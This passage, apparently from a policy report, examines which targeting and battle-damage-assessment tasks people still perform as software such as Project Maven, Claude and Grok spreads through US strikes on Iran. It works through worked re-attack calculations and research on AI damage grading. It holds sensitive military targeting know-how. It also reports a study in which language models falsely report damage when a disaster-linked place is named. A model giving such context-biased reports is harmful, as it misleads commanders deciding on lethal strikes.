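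Grossi based his conclusion about function mainly on engineering. Centrifuges spin so fast that a shock can wreck them even if it leaves the hall standing. Someone who knew only what the craters looked like could not have worked this out. Software with the same knowledge of centrifuges could also make the inference, but a program trained only to grade visible damage could have assessed only the holes in the mountainside.

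The case also suggests a reason to separate the people who assess a strike from those who ordered it. Trump and Hegseth had an interest in the strike's success. Caine left it to the intelligence agencies to assess the specific damage, and the Air Force document archived by FAS likewise gives intelligence staff primary responsibility for damage assessment, with operations staff contributing.

As of the summer of 2026, nobody had settled the matter by inspecting the site. Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in early June that the agency also had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. On June 23, a day after Vice President Vance announced that inspectors would return to Iran, the Iranian foreign ministry said it had no plans for inspections of the damaged sites, according to Ammon News' *Iran says UN watchdog will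 not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026). Satellite imagery described in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* showed repairs at two other Iranian sites but no restoration work at Fordow. The lack of work there could mean that the plant is beyond repair or that the government has moved its efforts elsewhere. If Iran still has the uranium and can enrich it at another site, the plant's destruction would have set back the nuclear program less than the word "obliterated" suggests.

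### Deciding whether to strike again

A commander with an uncertain report still has to decide whether to strike again. Invented numbers for the launcher help show how the report informs that decision.

Based on the weapon's record, there is a 0.7 probability that the launcher has been destroyed. A verification fly-by then produces a report. The probability that it reads "destroyed" is 0.9 if the launcher has been destroyed and 0.3 if it has survived, perhaps because scorched paint can be mistaken for destruction.

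- Chance of a correct "destroyed" report: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- Chance of a mistaken "destroyed" report: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- Chance that the launcher is destroyed, given that report: 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875

The probability that a target is destroyed but reported "not destroyed" is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability that it survives and is reported "not destroyed" is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A "not destroyed" report therefore lowers the probability of destruction from 0.7 to 0.07 ÷ 0.28 = 0.25. One in four "not destroyed" reports is wrong, compared with one in eight "destroyed" reports.

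The next step requires assigning losses, in whatever units the commander chooses. In this example, a surviving launcher counts as a loss of 5, and a second strike counts as a loss of 1 and works 70 percent of the time. The chance that the launcher has survived is *s*.

- Expected cost of leaving it alone: 5*s*
- Expected cost of striking again: 1 + 0.3 × 5*s* = 1 + 1.5*s*

Striking again has a lower expected loss than leaving the launcher alone when 5*s* is greater than 1 + 1.5*s*, where *s* is the chance that the launcher survived. This is true when *s* is above 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29. After a "destroyed" report *s* is 0.125, so the commander should leave the launcher alone. After a "not destroyed" report it is 0.75, so a second strike is worthwhile.

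The costs came from nowhere in the video. If either of them changes, the same report can lead to a different decision:

| Situation | Cost if the launcher survives | Cost of a second strike | Strike again if *s* exceeds | After "destroyed" | After "not destroyed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1 | 0.29 | Leave it | Strike |
| Launcher within range of a crowded base | 20 | 1 | 0.07 | Strike | Strike |
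| Families have gathered near the wreck | 5 | 3 | 0.86 | Leave it | Leave it |

An analyst could give the commander the same assessment of the launcher in all three cases. A camera may well show that families have gathered, but the commander must judge how much their safety should count against the danger from the launcher. The law limits that judgment and may forbid the second strike however the commander weighs the two. A program can do the calculation quickly once it has been told how much weight to give each harm. If its designers fix those weights in advance, they make part of the commander's decision, probably without knowing about the base or the families.

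The 70 percent figure also involves a judgment, because it applies only if the first missile failed through bad luck. If it failed because the launcher sits under a thick concrete roof, a second missile of the same type will probably fail as well. At a 20 percent chance of success, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (0.2 × 5) = 1, so a second strike would never be worthwhile, even if the commander were certain that the launcher had survived. Whoever writes the re-attack recommendation therefore has to explain why the first strike failed, and may have to recommend a different weapon.

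The same calculation gives the value of the fly-by. Without it, *s* is 0.3, slightly above the threshold, so the commander should strike again, at an expected cost of 1.45. The fly-by lowers the expected cost to about 1.05, because the commander usually avoids a pointless strike. It is therefore worth up to 0.4, less than half the cost of a missile strike. If sending the aircraft back would put it in serious danger or take it away from a more important search, the commander would do better to skip the fly-by and strike again.

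Diehl and Sloan describe a "continuous tug-of-war" over sensors between people looking for tomorrow's targets and people assessing damage to today's. They report that many officers thought damage assessment used too many sensors. Precision weapons had become so accurate that commanders were increasingly accepting the predicted damage instead of waiting for a formal assessment. Some defense officials who spoke to GAO also thought prediction could sometimes replace full visual confirmation.

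The example gives them some support. If the initial chance of destruction is 0.95 instead of 0.7, a "not destroyed" report raises the chance of survival only to about 0.27. That is still below the threshold of 0.29, so the commander would leave the launcher alone whatever the pass found, and making the pass would waste time.

But the 0.95 has to be right, and a weapon's test record gives only the odds that a bomb will destroy what it was aimed at. It doesn't show whether the tank was a decoy made of milk cartons or who was in the house next door. Diehl and Sloan report a further objection, that even an accurate prediction of damage doesn't establish the effect on the target system. Skipping the fly-by seems reasonable for a well-studied building with nobody living nearby, but it is harder to defend for an object that a crew identified as a launcher ten minutes earlier through gaps in the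 trees.

Passes can also be worthless when a buried plant looks much the same from above whether or not its machines still work. The report will then be "destroyed" about as often in either case, so the chance of destruction stays at 0.7 after any number of passes. More flights over Fordow would have had this problem, but an inspector in the centrifuge hall could have checked the machines directly.

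### Slow reports and too few analysts

All of this depends on the report arriving before the commander has to decide, and for much of the period from 1991 to 2003 it often arrived too late.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon concluded that damage assessment had been "slow and inadequate". GAO found that assessors had covered only 41 percent of the strategic targets it reviewed from that war. Commanders who didn't know the state of a target sometimes attacked it again to be safe, and some of those strikes were probably unnecessary. This uncertainty could also slow ground troops, who had to get close to the enemy to learn what was left.

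In August 2000 the Pentagon set up a joint test to find out what was going wrong. Its staff watched the 2002 exercise in South Korea, collected data from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and tried out remedies in a second Korean exercise in 2003. The test ended in September 2004. Diehl and Sloan's account of its findings contains few cases of analysts misreading a picture. Most of the trouble came before or after anyone looked at one:

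- Staff posted assessments to the command's website up to four hours late.
- Two computer systems used different versions of the same message format, which caused a 24-hour backlog.
- Parts of each assessment sat in separate databases with no links between them, so few people could find the current state of a target.
- Assessors in the air operations center weren't using the software that listed last-minute target changes, so they risked sending sensors to look at targets that nobody had struck.

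The exercise's own simulation software caused part of the 24-hour backlog, so the figure isn't a measure of wartime delays. But reporting in the real wars had similar faults. GAO cites the test's finding that US Central Command, which ran the war in Afghanistan, received mission reports in at least 23 formats. Staff had to retype and rearrange them by hand.

Most of the remedies were simple. The test team built a shared database where anyone could look up whether an aircraft had hit a target, how badly the target was damaged, and whether assessors recommended another strike. The team also replaced a manual process for special operations forces with a way to send strike results over the network in near real time. People still judged the damage, and the software passed their judgments to those who needed them. Even someone who wants people to make every assessment could welcome this kind of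 automation.

It is less clear how much the remedies achieved. The Pentagon's summary of the test, *Joint Battle Damage Assessment (JBDA)*, calls it a success and reports 19 permanent improvements, but gives no before-and-after times. GAO was more cautious in June 2004, noting that commands could choose whether to adopt the changes and that many outside Korea had not. These findings are also more than 20 years old, and military networks have changed a great deal since.

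The shortage of trained people was harder to fix with a database. Central Command normally had three to five full-time staff for damage assessment. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq it built up to about 60, still a fraction of its estimated need, and many of the newcomers had to learn on the job. The military had no career specialty in damage assessment, so officers had little reason to seek the training, and no comprehensive system tracked those who had taken it. The test team wrote a self-study course on compact disc for untrained arrivals. It also arranged for an Air Force Reserve squadron to supply the same trained assessors to each Korean exercise, so that at least some of the assessors would have experience.

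## Which mission tasks people still perform

The assessors in the Korean exercises judged damage themselves and used software mainly to pass on their reports. By 2026 the US military used software far more to examine and sort imagery, but official policy still required a person to sign off on the most important judgments. The table shows US practice as far as public evidence allows, and "reportedly" marks entries based on press reports or outside research. The last column gives the main reason a person still does each task: the technology isn't good enough, a rule reserves the task for a person, or the organization hasn't changed how it works.

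| Task | Software's part | Who signs for it | Why a person still has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass detection | Does it on many video and satellite feeds | An analyst validates the labels | Mostly automated already |
| Identification | Proposes a label | Analysts and crew, under the commander | Technology |
| Choice of target | Proposes and ranks candidates | The commander, after legal advice | Rule |
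| Weapon release | Suggests a weapon and carries the order | The commander approves, the crew releases | Rule |
| Decision to fly a verification pass | Can help match sensors to tasks | Command staff or the crew | Organization |
| Physical damage | Reportedly proposes findings | Intelligence staff | Organization |
| Functional damage | Reportedly combines the evidence | Intelligence staff | Technology |
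| Re-attack | Reportedly helps refine target lists | Staff recommend, the commander decides | Organization for the advice, rule for the decision |
| Possible civilian harm | No documented part after a strike | The command that made the strike | Technology and organization |

The signature in the first row doesn't cover the hours of video in which the detector found nothing. But without the detector, people would seldom have watched that video carefully. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, cites US officers who say that analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence material typically collected, so a person would probably also have missed any launcher that the detector misses in the other 96 percent.

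### How Project Maven changed the analyst's job

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use computer vision for the first review of drone video, because its drones were recording more than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes footage from Iraq and Afghanistan that nobody reviewed. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his command was often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" for lack of analysts. The video that people did watch got uneven attention. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, gives an example in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

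*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson explains that its developers had adapted models that recognized things like wedding cakes and bridal veils, and that on the battlefield these models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. The project then sent skilled drone analysts to win the operators back.

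During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Another quickly detected a farmer whom US forces were about to target. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, though they called off the strike in time. Yet more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, according to Kraus. A detector with that error rate can still be useful if someone has time to check every alarm, as in the launcher example. However, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, finds no evidence that the early experiments in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

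Google, an early contractor, withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir became the main builder. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows the algorithms' detections and other intelligence on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before that, according to the project's founding chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

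The system draws a yellow box around each object that a model has labeled in live video, and analysts confirm or reject the label. On the same screen, a user can select a detection as a target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. People who used to search video now spend more of their time checking what software has found. This checking can be very fast. One officer described the rhythm to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Without knowing how often that officer rejected a detection, we can't tell whether the officer was really checking them.

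In exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is the best-known measure of the system's value, but it concerns efficiency, and CSIS gives no figure for how many of the targets were correct. From 2022, the corps also used Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, up to 267 in a day. In February 2024, according to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

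Late in 2024 Palantir began adding Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to Maven. Language models let users question the system in ordinary English, and a former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can also find patterns in thousands of detections over time. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on because the parts of Maven that assess damage and combine data predate such models. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain in speed from computer vision.

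By January 2026 all the major US combatant commands were using Maven, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. In March the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

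### What is documented about Iran

The United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. In a video released on March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), said that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He said that AI tools, which he didn't name, helped his staff sift data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total above 13,000 by April 6 and listed Reapers and LUCAS one-way attack drones among the aircraft used.

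Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, confirmed that the campaign had used Maven to strike those 13,000 targets. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* adds that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples. In June Stanley went further in a sworn declaration, crediting Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI, with helping to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in four days. According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he didn't explain how operators had used Grok. The government filed the declaration to defend a power plant that supplies xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to stress the military's need for Grok.

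A Central Command spokesperson told Manson that AI tools generate "points of interest", a military term for everything that comes before a decision to target. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, but this claim is about passing on information that someone has already judged.

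None of the target totals separate the targets that software found from those a crew spotted. Defense One relays an account of US targeting in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike. Many of the 1,000 or so targets struck in the first 24 hours may have come from such a database. General Dan Caine's count of 4,000 dynamic targets, which Joint Base San Antonio published, is a better guide to the near-real-time work. That is about 105 a day over 38 days, and someone had to find, identify and approve each one at short notice.

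Press reports give more detail about what the software did. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One, however, says Claude doesn't recommend targets directly.

According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal account, damage assessment software combines images, radar, heat signatures and mass spectroscopy, a form of chemical analysis, into a list of possible conclusions. The results then help refine the list of later targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a system that can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new output from them, which would bring it close to recommending re-attacks. RUSI's *Defence AI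 Beyond the Headlines* also lists post-strike assessment among the tasks that AI tools assist with or perform, but finds the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

The officials said less about damage assessment. Stanley's declaration listed Maven's uses as "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Palantir's list of six basic capabilities, which CSIS calls nonexhaustive, includes detection and target management but not damage assessment. The press accounts are plausible because Maven already receives many of the sensor feeds that an assessor needs. But they describe software that offers possible conclusions, so someone still has to choose one, and no public measure shows how often the right one is on the list. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

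The damage assessments soon came into dispute. Caine said that US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defense systems and struck more than 450 ballistic missile storage facilities. He described these and other systems as "gone". By May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting intelligence assessments suggesting that the president and his military advisers had overestimated the damage US forces could do to missile sites. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites classified assessments that Iran still had roughly 70 percent of its prewar missiles and had rebuilt 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

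The rebuilt sites don't prove that anyone misjudged the damage, since an assessor could have been right in March about a site that Iran had repaired by May. The remaining missiles are harder to reconcile with the word "gone". According to Small Wars Journal, deep underground facilities made a full damage assessment nearly impossible. Ships were easier to assess because they are hard to hide underground. A US official told CBS News that damage assessments showed much of Iran's conventional navy destroyed, while other officials said the Revolutionary Guard's fleet of smaller vessels was still partly intact.

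### Ukraine's drones and the planned US escorts

Ukrainian forces use far more drones than the United States. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. Even a strike with one first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by its camera, typically takes three to six people. They include a pilot, an operator who watches sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. This crew makes most of the judgments in the table without the large staff that supports a Reaper.

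Most of these drones fall or drift off course if jamming or terrain cuts the link to the pilot. However, software that recognizes targets and helps with navigation is now routine, and it may let a drone complete an attack after losing its link. The pilot still chooses the target beforehand, but once the link is lost, can't call off the attack if someone walks into view. *Defining Autonomy* finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so it uses "autonomous" inconsistently.

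A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own camera, so another drone has to film the result. Ukrainian units often send reconnaissance and attack drones together, and the battlefield software Delta carries live video with some AI analysis. A commander can therefore see the damage almost at once and send another drone.

Cheap drones can also make the damage report less useful. In the launcher example, cutting the cost of a second strike from 1 to 0.1 lowers the chance of the launcher's survival needed to justify that strike from 0.29 to about 0.03. After a "destroyed" report, the chance that the launcher survived is still 0.125, so the commander should strike again anyway. With these numbers, the report doesn't affect the decision, and a unit with spare drones could skip the assessment. But the calculation leaves out anyone who has come to help the wounded, so someone still has to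 check the video for them.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft would reverse the ratio of people to aircraft seen in Ukraine. A fighter pilot directing one or more of these unmanned jets while flying another aircraft can't study video the way a Reaper's sensor operator does. The jet's software would therefore have to do most of the detection and much of the identification, even if the pilot keeps the decision to fire. Damage assessment might be easier in air combat, because an enemy aircraft that breaks up plainly no longer functions. If the jets attacked bridges or bunkers, functional damage would again be hard to assess.

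### Why people still have these tasks

The main change needed for software to take over target selection and weapon release would be an order. Maven can already propose a target, rank it, suggest a weapon and carry the command to strike, so in many cases the missing step is approval. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One, and Cooper's statement amounts to a public promise to follow it. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, describes the standard more loosely in Task & Purpose, as whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's support to Ukraine, expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

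Dropping the rule wouldn't make the software reliable. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the US drones meant to attack without a pilot. In tests, algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. She says US planners might accept such software in a stretch of sea that civilian ships had been told to leave, because almost anything it found there would be hostile, but they would be much more careful in a city. So the main obstacle to automatic attack may be a rule or the technology, depending on the location.

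Technical limits are the main obstacle to automating identification in cluttered scenes and the assessment of functional damage. Software now detects objects and flags anomalies in much of the imagery that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handles. But SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for 'always-on' intelligence* reports that it interprets context less well than human analysts. The gap grows when the judgment concerns the whole enemy system. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that current targeting systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

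People may also be unable to do tasks that machines fail at. No analyst could see into Iran's underground missile bunkers, for example. People still assess the damage in such cases because a commander needs an answer and somebody has to be responsible for it. An analyst can say how uncertain the answer is and ask for other evidence, but software could be designed to do both.

Organizational habit best explains why people still decide on verification passes and grade visible damage. A pass that releases no weapon raises few of the objections to automated killing, and choosing an aircraft for it by distance and fuel resembles the matching Maven already does for strikes. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency is only now building an AI platform with a collection-management function, according to GovCIO's *DOW CDAO, Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value*. Automating physical damage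 assessment is an older idea, and a Pentagon information center was collecting research on it by 2022, according to *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022). If the press accounts from Iran are right, damage assessment is already moving to software, and people will soon check the software's damage labels as they now check its detections.

People still both recommend and decide on re-attack, but for different reasons. Software could draft the recommendation once damage reports are in a form it can use, and getting them into that form is mainly an organizational problem. The decision to strike again is another choice of target, so the same rule reserves it for a commander.

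People still investigate reports of possible civilian harm, partly because the work requires witnesses, hospital records and other evidence from the ground. Software could help match these reports with the log of strikes, but there is no public sign that US forces use it this way. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian harm work as sharp, and RUSI thinks the cuts probably contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. With fewer staff and no software to replace them, the Pentagon will probably investigate fewer reports properly.

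## Can machines judge unfamiliar or deceptive scenes?

People still identify targets in cluttered scenes and assess functional damage mainly because software does these jobs less reliably. Many supporters of human control generalize from such cases. Their argument from competence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Missions bring events that no designer foresaw.
2. Enemies deceive.
3. People handle novelty and deception better than software does.
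4. So people should keep the mission-level judgments.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third compares people with software, so it may have become false since it was first written.

### The 1996 study

An early version of the argument comes from the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that studied unmanned aircraft in 1996. Pilots then still had to take off and land the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, by hand. In the chapter *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, the panel answered people who thought that automation would make operators less important. It gave these reasons for thinking otherwise:

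- Nobody can anticipate everything that may happen in flight, including malfunctions, new orders, enemy countermeasures and intrusions by friendly forces.
- A person may have little time to respond, and so must already understand the situation.
- Automation usually takes over the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones to people.
- Airliners, nuclear power plants and oil refineries still needed operators after engineers had automated them.
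- A human is still responsible for the success of the mission.

Competence is only part of the question, because a human could be responsible for the mission even if software were better at every task in it. When response times are short, a person who has lost track of the situation may even do worse than a machine.

The panel also pointed out that engineers can work out what happens when one part fails, but cannot check every combination of failures. A system with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 possible pairs of faults and about 166 million sets of three. The panel thought that human "flexibility and capability for inductive reasoning" justified keeping trained pilots who could intervene, at least for the foreseeable future.

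It did not treat automation as all or nothing. Its five categories of human-machine interaction appear below, with examples from imagery work added.

| Category | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person works unaided | Searching a photograph by eye |
| Augmented | A device amplifies the person's senses or strength | Using an infrared camera |
| Tele-operated | A person controls remote sensors and machinery | Steering a Reaper's camera by satellite |
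| Supervised | A computer directs the work and a person oversees it | Checking the labels that software puts on video |
| Independent | The system acts and learns with minimal human intervention | Software that sorts video and reports targets unchecked |

The panel complained that designers too often assumed they should fully automate everything they could. It wanted them to choose a category for each function, using criteria such as the probability of success, the time available, the cost and the state of the technology. By these criteria, a person might normally authorize the release of a lethal weapon, while software might be allowed to intercept a ballistic missile just after launch, because no person could react in time. Simulations would then test whether the choice was right.

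The study supports a weaker conclusion than many who make the argument from competence want. The panel had "strong reservations" about replacing people entirely on many missions in the near term, but it also saw "increasing potential" in AI and expected it to take over many low-level, rule-based decisions. It wanted better measures of human performance, partly to help decide which tasks software could do adequately, and it asked the Air Force to review its advice as experience grew.

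### Events that no designer foresaw

In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), members of a NATO task group, described automation as "brittle" because designers typically fix its decision rules in code at the start, and those rules cannot resolve circumstances the designers didn't imagine. They recommended high levels of automation for rigid tasks but advised against them for command and control.

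In 2015 Steven Rogers, the Air Force Research Laboratory's senior scientist for automatic target recognition, said machines lacked imagination, by which he meant the ability to fill gaps in the data and quickly build a new mental model of a situation. According to Defense One's *Robots Won't Be Taking These Military Jobs Anytime Soon*, he thought replacing the people who watch drone video would be impossible without a major breakthrough. He said the military had "thrown billions of dollars" at target recognition and still didn't have it.

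Both explanations are now dated. Image software learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and it now does the first pass over much of the video that Rogers's airmen had to watch. General-purpose AI models can also answer questions about kinds of scenes that nobody specifically trained them to judge. The first premise still holds because nobody can collect examples of everything in advance, but we can't infer from it how badly software performs when examples are missing. Researchers who study building damage have measured this.

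### How well software grades damage

Most public tests use satellite images of buildings after natural disasters. These images are an imperfect substitute for drone video of a missile launcher, but the task is similar because both involve comparing before and after pictures to judge how badly something is damaged. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, October 2026) reviews this research. The standard dataset, xBD, covers about 850,000 buildings in 19 disasters. Human annotators gave each building one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.

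About three-quarters of the buildings are undamaged, so a program that always answered "no damage" would be right 75 percent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. If 100 buildings are damaged and a program flags 100, of which 80 really are damaged, it has 20 false alarms and 20 misses:

- F1 = (2 × 80) ÷ (2 × 80 + 20 + 20) = 0.80

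The first model that the creators of xBD tried scored only 0.27. The best model in the review scored 0.82 on a combined test of finding buildings and grading their damage. No winning team in the contests based on xBD scored above 0.8, according to *Effective Damage Data Generation by Fusing Imagery with Human Knowledge* (Wei, Ardiles-Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly from the Air Force Research Laboratory. These figures are only roughly comparable because researchers score the task differently.

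In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 53,850 buildings from xBD. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the four damage grades, were between 0.79 and 0.82, but every model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. Disasters usually damage whole neighborhoods, so a model can score well by judging a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. This weakness matters a great deal after a missile strike, which may destroy one house and leave the rest of the street standing.

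To test whether the surroundings caused the errors, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, unaltered, into other neighborhoods. Seven of the models recognized the damage in only 11 to 23 percent of the damaged buildings placed among intact ones. The models classified 73 to 87 percent of the intact buildings placed among badly damaged ones as damaged. When the researchers removed the buildings but left the damaged surroundings, the models still gave a damage grade to more than half of the empty sites.

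An assessor knows which building the missile was aimed at, but giving the software that information may not help it much. Two of the nine models received each building's outline as input and still missed 37 and 44 percent of the isolated damaged buildings.

Hiding the surroundings isn't a full solution either. A model that saw only the building and a thin rim around it was hardly affected by the moves, but it scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.79 for a similar model that saw the surroundings. It also still missed about four in ten of the isolated destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues did better by adding two small models to each existing one, which cut false alarms caused by damage around intact buildings by 40 to 69 percent. On a synthetic test of isolated damage, detection rose from 1–6 percent to 13–39 percent, so the improved software still missed most of the damage.

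### From disasters to a war zone

War damage is a harder test for a program trained only on storms and earthquakes. In *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024) applied four networks from the winning entry in the xBD contest to Mariupol, a Ukrainian city that suffered widespread destruction in 2022. They used one satellite image from July 2021 and one from August 2022, covering the 16 square kilometers with the worst damage. Civil engineering experts graded 3,905 buildings by eye, and the grades for another 2,405 came from a United Nations analysis.

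The researchers first tested the networks without further training. They then trained the networks on three-quarters of the area and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had tested every quarter. With three grades of damage, the networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47 without local training, and the best scored 0.59 with it. On the easier question of whether a building was damaged at all, the best score after training was 0.69.

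The F1 scores of the network that did best on three grades show where the training helped:

| Grade | Before local training | After local training |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Moderate damage | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Severe damage or destroyed | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Local examples helped most with moderate damage, which went from the worst-scoring category to the best. But someone had to grade thousands of buildings first, which is impossible during a single flight. The largest of the four networks didn't improve, probably because it had too few examples for its size.

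Cioppa and colleagues describe similar results from BRIGHT, a newer dataset that adds radar images and some human-made disasters. Models with no labeled examples from a disaster averaged below 40 percent on a measure of overlap between predicted and true damage areas, compared with about 50 percent when they had trained fully on that disaster. Giving the best model a single labeled example raised its score from 39.4 to 43.2 percent.

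### Why middle grades and new regions are hard

The middle damage grades depend on signs such as cracked walls or a bulging facade, which may not show in a satellite image taken from directly overhead. A drone can photograph the walls from several angles and capture details a few centimeters across, so tests on satellite images may overstate the difficulty of grading damage from a good verification fly-by.

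Damage grades are vague, so better pictures wouldn't remove every difficulty. In xBD, "minor damage" covers missing roof elements, visible cracks, a partly burned building and water around the structure. Another common scheme includes the grade "possibly damaged", which Cioppa and colleagues criticize for describing the annotator's uncertainty instead of the building's condition. A building with that grade may count as intact under the BRIGHT scheme. Risso and colleagues merged "severe damage" with "destroyed" partly because the boundary between them can be arbitrary even for experts.

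Examples of intermediate damage are also scarce. Wei and colleagues report that the "no damage" label was about eight times as common as "minor damage" in the training data. To get more examples, they used a general-purpose AI model to generate satellite images of damaged buildings. A damage classifier scored about as well on these images as on real ones, which suggests they were realistic. The researchers had not yet shown that training on the generated images improves a classifier's grading of real damage.

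Programs have difficulty in new regions because building materials, roofs and street layouts vary from place to place. A program that has learned to associate gray, irregular surfaces with rubble may mistake intact roofs for rubble in a town where they look similar. Many published scores come from tests in the same area where the program was trained, so they overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

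None of these tests shows that people would do better. Human annotators supplied the answers that counted as correct, often by looking at the same kind of images, so the tests could not reveal the annotators' own mistakes. If an engineer in Mariupol misjudged a building and the software got it right, the test would have counted the software's answer as an error. A fair comparison would score both the software and a separate group of analysts against the findings of inspectors who had entered the buildings.

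### Models that know about the place

The programs in these tests had no information about the world beyond their training images. The strongest AI models can now process a written request and an image using what they learned from text. That information looks much like the background knowledge that Rogers thought machines lacked. It can help, but it also causes a new kind of error.

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, tested 27 such models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They showed each model images of intact and damaged buildings from 43 disasters and asked whether there was damage. They then asked again about each image, this time naming a place first but not mentioning any disaster.

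| Place named in the request | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The real place, known for a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place not known for disasters | 2.5% | 54.5% |

An operator who names a place known for a disaster, even to be helpful, would make a damage report less trustworthy. If half the scenes are damaged, as in this test, about one in seven damage reports is wrong when such a place is named, compared with about one in 23 when the named place has no well-known disaster.

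Naming the place raised false alarms by 16.9 percentage points when the models saw pictures of an intact area from both before and after the disaster, about three times the increase with the later picture alone. When the request included a disaster's place and date, the models reported damage in 9.2 percent of answers about a plain gray image. In ten models whose inner workings the researchers could examine, the name left the visual information intact but shifted the answer toward "yes" at a later stage, so sharper cameras alone would not fix the problem.

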